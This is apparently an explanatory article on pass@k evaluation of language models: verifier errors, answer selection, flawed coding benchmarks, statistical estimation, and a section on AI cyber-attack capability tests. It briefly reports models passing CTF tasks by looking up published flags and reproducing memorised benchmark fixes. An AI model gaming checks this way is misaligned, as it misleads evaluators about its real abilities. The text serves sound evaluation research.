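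where p₂ is the chance that the second try succeeds given that the first one failed, and so on. Suppose p₁ is 0.01 and every failure teaches the agent enough to add another 0.01. Twenty tries then succeed with a probability of about 90%, compared with 18% for twenty independent tries at 0.01. Feedback can also do harm: if the agent keeps repairing a proof built on a bad idea, its chances may fall, and it would do better to start again.

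Requena and colleagues compared independent attempts with repeated revision on 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems. When general-purpose models wrote independent proofs, 20 attempts solved only around 5% of the problems, and further samples helped very little. They then put the models in a simple loop, where the model proposes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model revises it using the error messages. This feedback improved performance more than any other part of the agent. Memory, such as the model's notes on what it learned from its failures, gave the next largest gain. Tools for searching Lean's mathematical library helped less.

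On LeanCat, a category theory test, Claude Opus 4.5 alone proved 8.25% of the statements with one attempt and 12.0% with four. The same model in the agent loop, with up to 50 rounds and search tools, proved 59.0% in a single run. It also proved 54.7% of the full PutnamBench in one run. Hilbert needed about a hundred times as many tokens to match that score.

Requena and colleagues report the agent's scores as pass@1, where k is the number of independent runs and each run includes its rounds of revision. This convention is reasonable, but a pass@1 of 54.7% can then include 50 calls to the proof checker, while a plain model gets only one proof at pass@1. Comparing the two requires stating the budget within each attempt as well as k.

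A user with a fixed budget can buy several short agent runs or one long one. A long run lets the agent build on partial progress, while new runs give it a chance to avoid an early mistake. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated cyber attacks that require many steps in sequence. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the computation per run grew by the same factor, and the researchers saw no plateau.

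### Security tests and the risk of rare success

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the evaluator hides a secret string, the flag, in a vulnerable computer system. The model has to break in to read the flag, so the evaluator can check its answer simply by comparing two strings.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, AISI tested it on a set of expert-level security tasks of this kind. OpenAI's system card, the safety document released with the model, gives the results for one and five attempts.

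| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 90.5% |

GPT-5.5 failed a third of the tasks with one attempt and fewer than a tenth with five. GPT-5.4 did about as well with five attempts as GPT-5.5 did with one, so the older model's pass@5 was an early hint of the next model's pass@1.

GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model AISI had tested but the second-highest pass@1. The margins of error, between 13 and 16 percentage points, are far too wide to establish that the ranking changes with the number of attempts. In later AISI figures, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 also ranked first on average accuracy, with 71.4% against 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview.

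The difference between average and best performance was larger on longer tasks. The system card also describes the security company Irregular's tests of GPT-5.4 on 11 extended attack scenarios. The model's average success rate was 9%, but it solved 5 of the 11 scenarios at least once. GPT-5.5 averaged 26% and solved 7.

AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. GPT-5.5 completed it in 1 of 10. If its true chance was about 10%, an evaluator who ran it only once would have had a 90% chance of recording a failure and might have concluded that the model couldn't do it. An attacker who could afford ten runs would have had about a 65% chance of at least one success.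 (A newer version of Mythos Preview has since completed this simulation and a second one that had defeated its predecessor, as AISI reports.)

An assessment at k = 1 is therefore a poor guide to what a patient attacker can do. An attacker needs only one success and can usually tell whether an attack worked, so he has his own verifier. In its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI reports only that the model solved 39.3% of 285 CTF challenges. Read as pass@1, that figure is compatible with a pass@5 anywhere from 39% to 92%. The gap matters especially for this model because its developer, Z.ai, has published the weights. Anyone with the hardware can run it as often as they like, and no provider can notice the repeated attempts.

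Pass@1 is still worth measuring because a failed attack on a live network may alert the defenders and spoil the next attempt, whereas a model can start a CTF task afresh after each failure. OpenAI reports pass@12, calculated from 16 runs, on professional CTF tasks. On a set of real vulnerabilities in web applications it reports pass@1, partly because a model that succeeds consistently might evade defences that detect large numbers of attempts. An assessment that reports pass@1 and pass@k for a larger k, with the budget for each run, covers attackers who need to avoid detection as well as those who can try many times.

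A model can submit a correct flag without having broken into anything. CAISI examined its records of models taking Cybench, another CTF test, and found that in at least 0.3% of them the model had succeeded by searching the internet for flags and published solutions. Allowing many attempts per task makes it more likely that even a rare shortcut like this will turn a failure into a recorded success.

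## How reliable must the verifier be?

The rarer a model's correct answers are, the more reliable the verifier must be. When a model is nearly always wrong, the verifier checks many incorrect answers for every correct one, and each is a chance for a false positive (accepting an incorrect answer). A false positive rate that hardly matters when half the attempts are correct can make nearly all accepted answers wrong when only one attempt in a thousand is correct.

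### The false-positive ceiling

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer, but also accepts a fraction f of the incorrect ones. A user samples attempts one at a time and stops at the first one the verifier accepts. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability p, and incorrect but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and she tries again, with the same probabilities as before. The answer she ends up with is therefore correct with probability

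p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The formula does not depend on the number of attempts. More attempts make her more likely to end up with an answer, but they can't make that answer more likely to be right, so the formula gives a ceiling on her success rate.

| Success probability, p | f = 0.2 | f = 0.02 | f = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 21% | 72% | 99.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 5% | 91% |

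If each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.001 and the verifier accepts a fraction f = 0.02 of wrong answers, a thousand attempts contain on average one correct answer and about 20 wrong ones that the verifier accepts. For accepted answers to be correct 95% of the time, the verifier can accept at most about 1 in 360 wrong answers when p is 0.05, and about 1 in 19,000 when p is 0.001. A proof checker meets even the stricter standard, because f is practically zero for the theorem as stated.

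The ceiling matters little when k is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact success rate for a user who makes k attempts and picks at random among the accepted answers. The rate is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.02, ten attempts give 37%, compared with 40% for a perfect verifier. A hundred attempts give 72%, compared with 99%. So a verifier can look fine in a small trial even though most of the attempts in a larger one would add little.

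Adding a second verifier can raise the ceiling a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent verifiers that each accept 2% of wrong answers will both accept only 0.04% of them. For p = 0.001, requiring both to accept raises the ceiling from 5% to 71%. If the second verifier makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the ceiling stays at 5%.

### Rejecting correct answers

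Verifiers also reject some correct answers (false negatives). Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and never accepts wrong ones. The user then needs 1/(tp) attempts on average instead of 1/p. A verifier that rejects half of all correct answers therefore doubles the average number of attempts, but the answer it accepts is still right. For this reason, *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) treats false negatives as a smaller problem than false positives.

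Rejecting correct answers does more harm when the verifier also accepts wrong ones, because the ceiling on accuracy becomes tp / (tp + (1 − p)f), where p is the probability that an attempt is correct, and t and f are the fractions of correct and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.02, rejecting half of the correct answers lowers the ceiling from 72% to 57%.

False negatives also reduce the success rate when there is no next attempt. Iyengar analysed a software agent whose bug fixes a language model had scored. The agent fixed 32.5% of bugs with one attempt at each. Discarding every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and the agent had no other attempts to replace them.

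More attempts cannot help if the verifier rejects every correct answer a model is likely to give. Stroebl and colleagues were unsure whether this happens in practice, but some tests in well-known software benchmarks reject almost all such answers.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect of false positives on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and longer test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the ground truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the longer ones counted as a false positive. They sampled at least 200 attempts per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem.

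One HumanEval problem requires a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program from the model CodeGen-6B also converted each number to an integer, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. Other false positives failed on empty lists, dropped duplicates or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families. In many cases it was strong enough that a weaker model could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts it made.

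The condition for this is simple. A weak model can never catch up by resampling if

strong model's pass@1 > weak model's accuracy among accepted answers.

The right-hand side is the weak model's ceiling. For example, a weak model with p = 0.3 on every problem and f = 0.1 has a ceiling of 81%, so it cannot match a strong model that gets 90% on the first try. On a real test, p and f both vary from problem to problem, so the ceiling must be computed for each problem and then averaged.

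This limit depends on the tests as much as on the model. The effect came largely from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analysed, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. Better tests would raise the limit, and a perfect verifier would raise it to pass@k. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, but someone with a new programming task often has no tests, and those a model writes may be worse.

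Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval data and found that, across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This result and the seemingly opposite one from Stroebl and colleagues can both be true because they use different denominators. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

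A strong model's wrong programs are presumably nearly right, so they are harder to catch, but there are far fewer of them. If a strong model has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31, about 97% of its accepted programs are correct. For a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, the figure is 88%. Because f depends on the model as well as the tests, anyone who changes the model should measure it again.

### When a wrong answer costs something

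So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. In practice it can be much worse, since a program with a hidden bug may go into use. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each accepted program that was correct a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each false positive. If no program passed the tests, the value was 0. They subtracted nothing for the attempts themselves.

Even when attempts were free, it was often best to stop early. When a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the harm was high enough, the best limit was zero, meaning that the model should not be used at all. When the harm was low, the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models did best with much higher limits, and Stroebl and colleagues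 could not find an intuitive reason for the difference. They also had no data on how much harm false positives do in practice, which would vary greatly between a throwaway script and security software.

After nine rejections, the tenth attempt is less likely to be correct than the first was, even though the model draws both in the same way, because each rejection is evidence that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of problem, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, the tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones.

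| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test | 58% | 42% |
| Success probability, p | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Chance that the tests reject an attempt | 10% | 65% |
| Accepted programs that are correct | 96% | 37% |

Before the first attempt, the problem has a 58% chance of being easy. After one rejection the chance is 17%, and after two it is 3%. By then the problem is almost certainly hard, and an accepted program for a hard problem is more likely to be wrong than right.

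With these values, the best limit is three attempts if the penalty for a false positive is 0.7 times the value of a correct program, two if it equals that value, and one if it is twice that value. If there is no penalty, further attempts never hurt. Pass@k does not penalize wrong answers, so it cannot show when a user should stop.

### Choosing without a checker

Many tasks have no tests or proof checker, and the user has to choose among the answers in some other way. Brown and colleagues tried three common methods on the MATH word problems:

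- A majority vote picks the most common final answer.
- A reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, picks the answer with the highest score.
- A weighted vote counts each answer in proportion to its reward-model score.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. All three selection methods had levelled off by about 100 attempts, and the one that improved most over the same range went from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra attempts produced correct answers to another 15% of the problems, but almost none of those answers were selected.

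Voting levels off because it selects the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time. A small vote might go either way, but a large one will almost certainly choose the wrong answer. As the number of attempts grows, the score from voting approaches the share of problems on which the correct answer is the most common one. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts raises coverage but has no chance of winning a vote.

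Choosing the solution with the highest verifier score can give worse results as the number of attempts grows. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, their set of school-level math problems. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems, the system returned the solution that the verifier ranked highest.

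With enough training data, this helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But for the 6-billion-parameter version, performance rose up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial" solutions, wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large model, which suggests that the verifier relied on fairly crude signs of a good solution.

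Suppose, for example, that 5% of a model's attempts are correct and 1 in 2,000 is a wrong answer that the verifier scores above any correct one. The verifier scores all other wrong answers below the correct ones. The system succeeds if the candidates include a correct answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones.

| Candidates | Pass@k | Highest-scoring answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
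| 100 | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 61% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 0.7% |

A verifier that only accepts or rejects does not cause this decline on a single problem, because choosing at random among the accepted answers gives the same chance of a correct one however many attempts are made. When the verifier gives scores, the system picks the highest-scoring candidate, so with enough attempts only the very top of the score range matters. If most answers there are wrong, the user gets a wrong answer even if the verifier is right about nearly every candidate.

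### Combining weak verifiers

These results show that some simple methods fail, but other ways of selecting an answer without a checker might still work. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct GSM8K answers and judged over 90% of them sound, so a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to look for.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, get much closer to pass@k with Weaver, a system that combines 33 verifiers (reward models and judging models). A plain average of the verifiers' scores works poorly because some verifiers are much better than others, but learning the right weights normally takes many labeled answers.

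Weaver estimates the weights mainly from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns every score into a vote for or against the answer and drops the least useful verifiers. A small labelled sample, about 1% of the problems, gives the overall share of correct answers. Weaver then looks for the accuracy of each verifier that would best explain the observed pattern of agreement. If two verifiers err independently, for example, the chance that both accept an answer is

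(share correct) × t₁t₂ + (share incorrect) × f₁f₂,

where t and f are each verifier's chances of accepting a correct and an incorrect answer. With 33 verifiers there are hundreds of such equations, enough to estimate all the rates. Bayes' rule then combines the votes into a probability that each answer is correct.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues drew 100 answers per problem from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. The differences were largest on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions.

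| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| First answer (pass@1) | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Average of ten top-ranked reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier (pass@100) | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The generation-verification gap is the difference between pass@k and the score after selection. It averaged 19.7 percentage points for voting and 4.2 for Weaver. Weaver's average score was slightly higher than the 86.7% that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini achieved with one attempt.

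Running every verifier on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of the performance and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. Weaver did less well on a set of 2024 competition problems with very few correct answers among the candidates. The false-positive ceiling is lowest when correct answers are that rare, which is also when a large k would otherwise help most.

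### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

Weaver's equations assume that verifiers' errors on any given answer are independent. Iyengar's analysis of the data released with Weaver suggests that this is often untrue. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judging models.

Adding more judges does not help much if they miss the same errors. Having several judges vote on each answer, instead of using one judge, lowers the ceiling on a problem if the vote raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Iyengar compared one randomly picked judge with the majority vote of nine random picks.

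| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Change in success with 64 attempts | about zero | +4.8 points |

A majority vote among the judges filtered out most wrong answers on GPQA. On MATH-500, the majority accepted enough wrong answers that the vote was no better than a single judge's verdict.

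Weaver's scores had the reverse pattern in the same analysis. The answer with the highest Weaver score was correct on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for answers selected by judges. On GPQA it was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than the answer selected by a single judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Iyengar used 646 GPQA questions, with answers from an older Llama model. The gap is still large enough to justify testing the method on one's own problems before relying on it.

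### Voting first, scoring second

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines voting with a reward model to guard against rare answers that are wrong but score highly. It first discards every final answer whose share of the attempts falls below a threshold, then picks the highest-scoring answer among the rest. The idea is that a reward model is least reliable on unusual answers, because its training data included few like them.

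They prove that this removes the penalty for sampling too much. Let ε be the typical error of the reward model's scores (the root mean square over the model's attempts). In the worst case, the loss from picking the highest-scoring of N attempts grows like ε√N. With the filter, once N is somewhat larger than 1/p, the loss stays at around ε/√p plus the reward model's error on the correct answer, however many more attempts are added.

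The guarantee still weakens as p falls. The term ε/√p is twice the reward model's error at p = 0.25 and 32 times the error at p = 0.001, where the reward model would have to be extremely accurate for the guarantee to be useful. The threshold in the proof also depends on p, which the user doesn't know.

The measured gains are small. When a model with 4 billion parameters made 500 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, choosing the highest-scoring answer solved 83.6% of the problems and majority voting solved 86.4%. Best-of-Majority solved between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold, so its best setting beat voting by only five problems. On harder competition problems, Best-of-Majority's performance held up as the number of attempts rose to 2,000, whereas choosing the highest-scoring answer tended to get worse.

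The filter discards rare answers even when they are correct. At the threshold that scored 87.4%, it kept only answers that appeared at least 8 times in 500 attempts. The method therefore cannot recover the rare successes that make pass@k so high at large k. It also relies on counting identical answers, so it suits numbers better than programs or proofs, which are seldom identical even when correct.

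### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

No selection method is best in every case, so Iyengar proposes running a small pilot before using the full budget. The user collects attempts at a set of problems with known answers, typically 8 to 64 per problem, and runs the verifier on them. A planner called SPLIT uses the results to estimate how p varies between problems, how often the verifier errs, and how much its errors coincide. It then predicts the success rate of each way to divide the budget and chooses the best.

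Iyengar tested the planner on problems outside the pilot, using published data from seven benchmarks. In every setting, a version of the planner came within 0.8 percentage points of the best division of the budget in hindsight. Each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The table shows the average loss when the user divides her budget between new answers and calls to judging models.

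| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |
| SPLIT | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |

Always using the strongest model failed for a different reason. It lost about 12 points on average on MATH because even one attempt by that model exceeded the small budgets. The planner used three attempts by a smaller model instead.

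For the software agent, the planner made the check stricter as the number of attempts grew, using no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. This fits the theory that rejecting a correct answer is the greater danger when there are few attempts, but accepting a wrong one becomes the greater danger when there are many. The planner needs a pilot with reliable labels, which someone has to produce for each new kind of task. The evidence is also limited to existing benchmarks, where the pilot problems resembled the later ones.

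If every candidate is wrong, selection cannot produce a correct answer, however the budget is divided. In *LLM-as-an-Improver*, Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026) use the verifier's criticisms to write new candidates: a repair of the best one, a repair of the runner-up, and a fresh solution. Across two models and eight tests, this raised accuracy over selection alone in nine of 16 comparisons, by at most 4 points, left it unchanged in four and lowered it in three. The method also solved some programming problems for which every original candidate was wrong.

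### When the benchmark's own tests are wrong

Published pass@k scores also depend on a verifier, the benchmark's grader, which can pass wrong solutions and fail correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution. Two of these problems involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference solutions sorted the items, but some of the model's solutions did not, so they passed only when the items happened to come out in the expected order.

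Of the 122 CodeContests problems with Python solutions, 35 have tests that reject some solutions the benchmark lists as correct. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. Some test inputs also break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number.

The effect of these errors depends on k. If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, a model that cannot solve a problem will appear to solve it 2% of the time with one attempt and 87% of the time with 100. A grader that rejects some correct answers mainly lowers pass@1, because with many attempts a model may produce an answer in a form the tests accept. Faulty tests can therefore change which model appears better, and at large k a model may score higher just because its answers vary more.

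OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports, in 2024 to solve this problem. Software engineers had reviewed the tasks and removed those with unfair tests. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tests rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

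For the first, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that were missing from the description. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

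The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. That is already more than the 5–10% error rate the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, and the review did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is now labeled "Flawed".

For the second reason, OpenAI prompted three companies' models for details of the tasks. All of them could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its chain of thought mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and the software version that introduced it.

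This casts doubt on very high scores. If the 89.6% that CAISI reported for Claude Mythos Preview covers all 500 problems, the model must have passed at least 30 of the 82 flawed ones. Knowing or guessing what the tests require would help a model pass those, even if it were no better at fixing software.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The company withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose tests wrongly require a check that 3 is not in a list to return "false" when the list doesn't contain 3.

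Weak tests also remain a problem. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which generates tougher tests for these benchmarks, found that one in five SWE-bench problems counted as solved had a wrong solution. Nearly half of the errors were in the basic logic of the fix, which passed the existing tests but failed on other cases.

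## How is pass@k estimated, and how certain is the result?

A published pass@k is an estimate even with a faultless grader, because nobody can observe a model's success probability p directly. The simplest method is to make k attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one correct answer. This is right on average but wasteful, since it records only whether each problem was solved. Chen and colleagues warned that the results can vary a lot between runs, and proposed the estimator that is now standard.

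### The standard estimator

The evaluator draws n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that are correct. The estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. C(n, k) counts all the groups of k attempts that one could pick from the n, and C(n − c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the share of groups with at least one correct answer. Averaging it over the problems gives pass@k.

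Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and k is 4. There are 70 possible groups of four attempts, and 15 of them contain only failures, so the pass@4 estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.786.

Putting the observed success rate c/n into the formula for pass@k tends to give too low an estimate. Here it gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k = 1 − 0.75^4, or 0.684. This is equivalent to drawing four attempts from the eight with replacement, so the same failed attempt can be drawn more than once, and the repeat adds no new chance of success.

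The standard estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the evaluation equals the true value. If k attempts are picked without looking at the results, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of groups in which all k attempts fail is an average over such groups, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k. The groups overlap, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its average.

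The estimate of 0.684 is exactly right if p is 0.25, but the evaluator doesn't know p, and a model with p = 0.25 gets exactly two of eight attempts right only 31% of the time. The table shows each method's estimate for every outcome.

| Correct out of 8 | Probability if p = 0.25 | Standard estimate | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 41.4% |
| 2 | 31.1% | 78.6% | 68.4% |
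| 3 | 20.8% | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| 4 | 8.7% | 98.6% | 93.8% |
| 5 or more | 2.7% | 100% | over 98% |
| Average | | 68.4% | 60.7% |

The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. Its estimated failure rate, (1 − c/n)^k, is a convex function of c/n, so by Jensen's inequality chance variation in c/n raises the average estimated failure rate. Chen and colleagues found that this underestimate does not fully disappear even when n is more than five times k. It does shrink as n grows, so a model can seem to improve under the shortcut just because it was sampled more times.

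The binomial coefficients can be enormous. With n = 200 and k = 100, C(n, k) has 59 digits, which can cause rounding errors. Cancelling the common factors gives an equivalent product with only c terms:

1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) · (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) · … · (1 − k/n).

For the example, this is 1 − (1 − 4/7)(1 − 4/8), or 0.786 again. If no attempt is correct, the product has no terms and counts as 1, so the estimate is 0. If fewer than k attempts fail, one of the terms is zero and the estimate is 1.

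### How many attempts are enough?

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an exact formula for the variance of the estimate on a single problem. Written in terms of failures, it is the sum, over r from 1 to k, of

P(r) · [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)],

where P(r) is the chance that two randomly chosen groups of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. Two such groups contain 2k − r different attempts between them, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^(2k−r). The more the groups overlap, the less independent information they carry.

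For p = 0.25 and k = 4, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.47 with four attempts, 0.29 with eight and 0.19 with 16. These errors partly average out over a test with many problems. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing 2k to 4k attempts, after calculating that this would keep the 95% margin of error from sampling within 2 percentage points on the 974 problems of MBPP.

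Estimating pass@k takes far more attempts when a model rarely succeeds. If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 0.001, then 256 attempts include at least one correct answer only 23% of the time. The other 77% of the time, the estimate is 0 for every k up to 256, although the true pass@256 is 23%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

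Zero successes is also weak evidence that p is zero. A model with p = 0.0116 would still fail all 256 attempts about 5% of the time, and its true pass@256 would be 95%. The usual error bar doesn't show this uncertainty because, as Milletarì and Kundu note, putting the observed success rate into the variance formula gives a standard error of exactly zero when every attempt fails.

Evaluators sometimes want pass@k for a k larger than the number of attempts they can run per problem. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, even with unlimited problems of the same kind. For example, suppose n = 1, Model A always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and Model C has p = 0.5 on every problem. Both models get half of their single attempts right, so these results can't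 distinguish them, even though pass@2 is 50% for A and 75% for C.

They measured how much this matters on the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues published. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, 16 attempts per problem were compatible with any pass@1000 from 83.2% to 99.9%. The value from all 10,000 attempts was 93.3%. With 64 attempts, the range narrowed to 93.2% to 93.4%. The range won't always narrow this fast, because the speed depends on how p varies between problems.

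Fitting a Beta distribution to the counts gives a single forecast instead of a range, but it requires assuming the shape of the part of the distribution that the data don't determine. In three of Singh and Singh's four cases, such forecasts of the failure rate at k = 1,000 were too high. In the fourth, the larger Llama model on GSM8K, the forecast was 0.001%, but the actual rate was about 0.2%. Nearly all of the actual failure rate came from one problem with p = 0.0013, and a smooth curve fitted to the other 126 problems did not account for it.

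### Attempts and problems

A pass@k score has two sources of error. The same model would get a different number of answers right if it tried again, and another set of problems, chosen in the same way, might be easier or harder. More attempts reduce only the first. For average accuracy on M problems with n attempts at each, the variance of the score is

(variance of p across problems) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (nM).

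*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of p is then 1/12, and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. Going from one attempt per problem to four halves the total variance, but more attempts can never reduce it by more than two thirds, and reducing it further requires more problems. The variance of pass@k splits in the same way, except that the chance of solving each problem in k attempts replaces p, and the exact variance above replaces p(1 − p)/n.

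Someone who cares only about the problems in the test can ignore the second source of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of important open problems, where the goal is to solve those particular ones. Most tests are meant to estimate performance on similar problems too, so both sources count.

One standard error covers both the variation between problems and the chance variation in the attempts. The evaluator computes the pass@k estimate for each problem, takes the standard deviation of these estimates, and divides it by the square root of the number of problems. Chance variation in the attempts already spreads out the estimates, so the evaluator does not need to add it separately. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses this standard error for its pass@k curves.

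A common mistake is to treat every attempt as independent evidence about the whole class of problems. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 problems with 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error of the average was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5 points, which would have kept shrinking with more attempts at the same 20 problems.

Related problems cause a similar error. MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, so a model that fails a question in one language will often fail it in the others. Miller found that allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error for Anthropic models. The standard error tripled on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage.

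### Comparing two models on the same problems

When two models attempt the same problems, the evaluator should subtract their estimates problem by problem. If dᵢ is the difference on problem i and D is the average difference over M problems, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − D)² / (M(M − 1)) ),

and the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from D − 1.96 SE to D + 1.96 SE. Miller gives this formula for scores in general, and it works for pass@k if each dᵢ is a difference between two pass@k estimates.

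Pairing can give a much narrower interval than combining the two models' separate standard errors. If one model leads by 4 percentage points on 100 problems, each model's per-problem estimates have a standard deviation of 40 points, and the per-problem differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the paired interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points, which just excludes zero. Combining the separate standard errors gives an interval from −7.1 to 15.1 points. Pairing helps because both models tend to do poorly on the same problems, and subtraction removes that shared variation.

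Wang calculated how large a difference in accuracy on HumanEval's 164 problems must be to be statistically significant at the 5% level. For two models that each solve about half the problems, the gap must be about 11 points with one attempt per problem and without pairing the models' results by problem. Either pairing the results or averaging over many attempts lowers it to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

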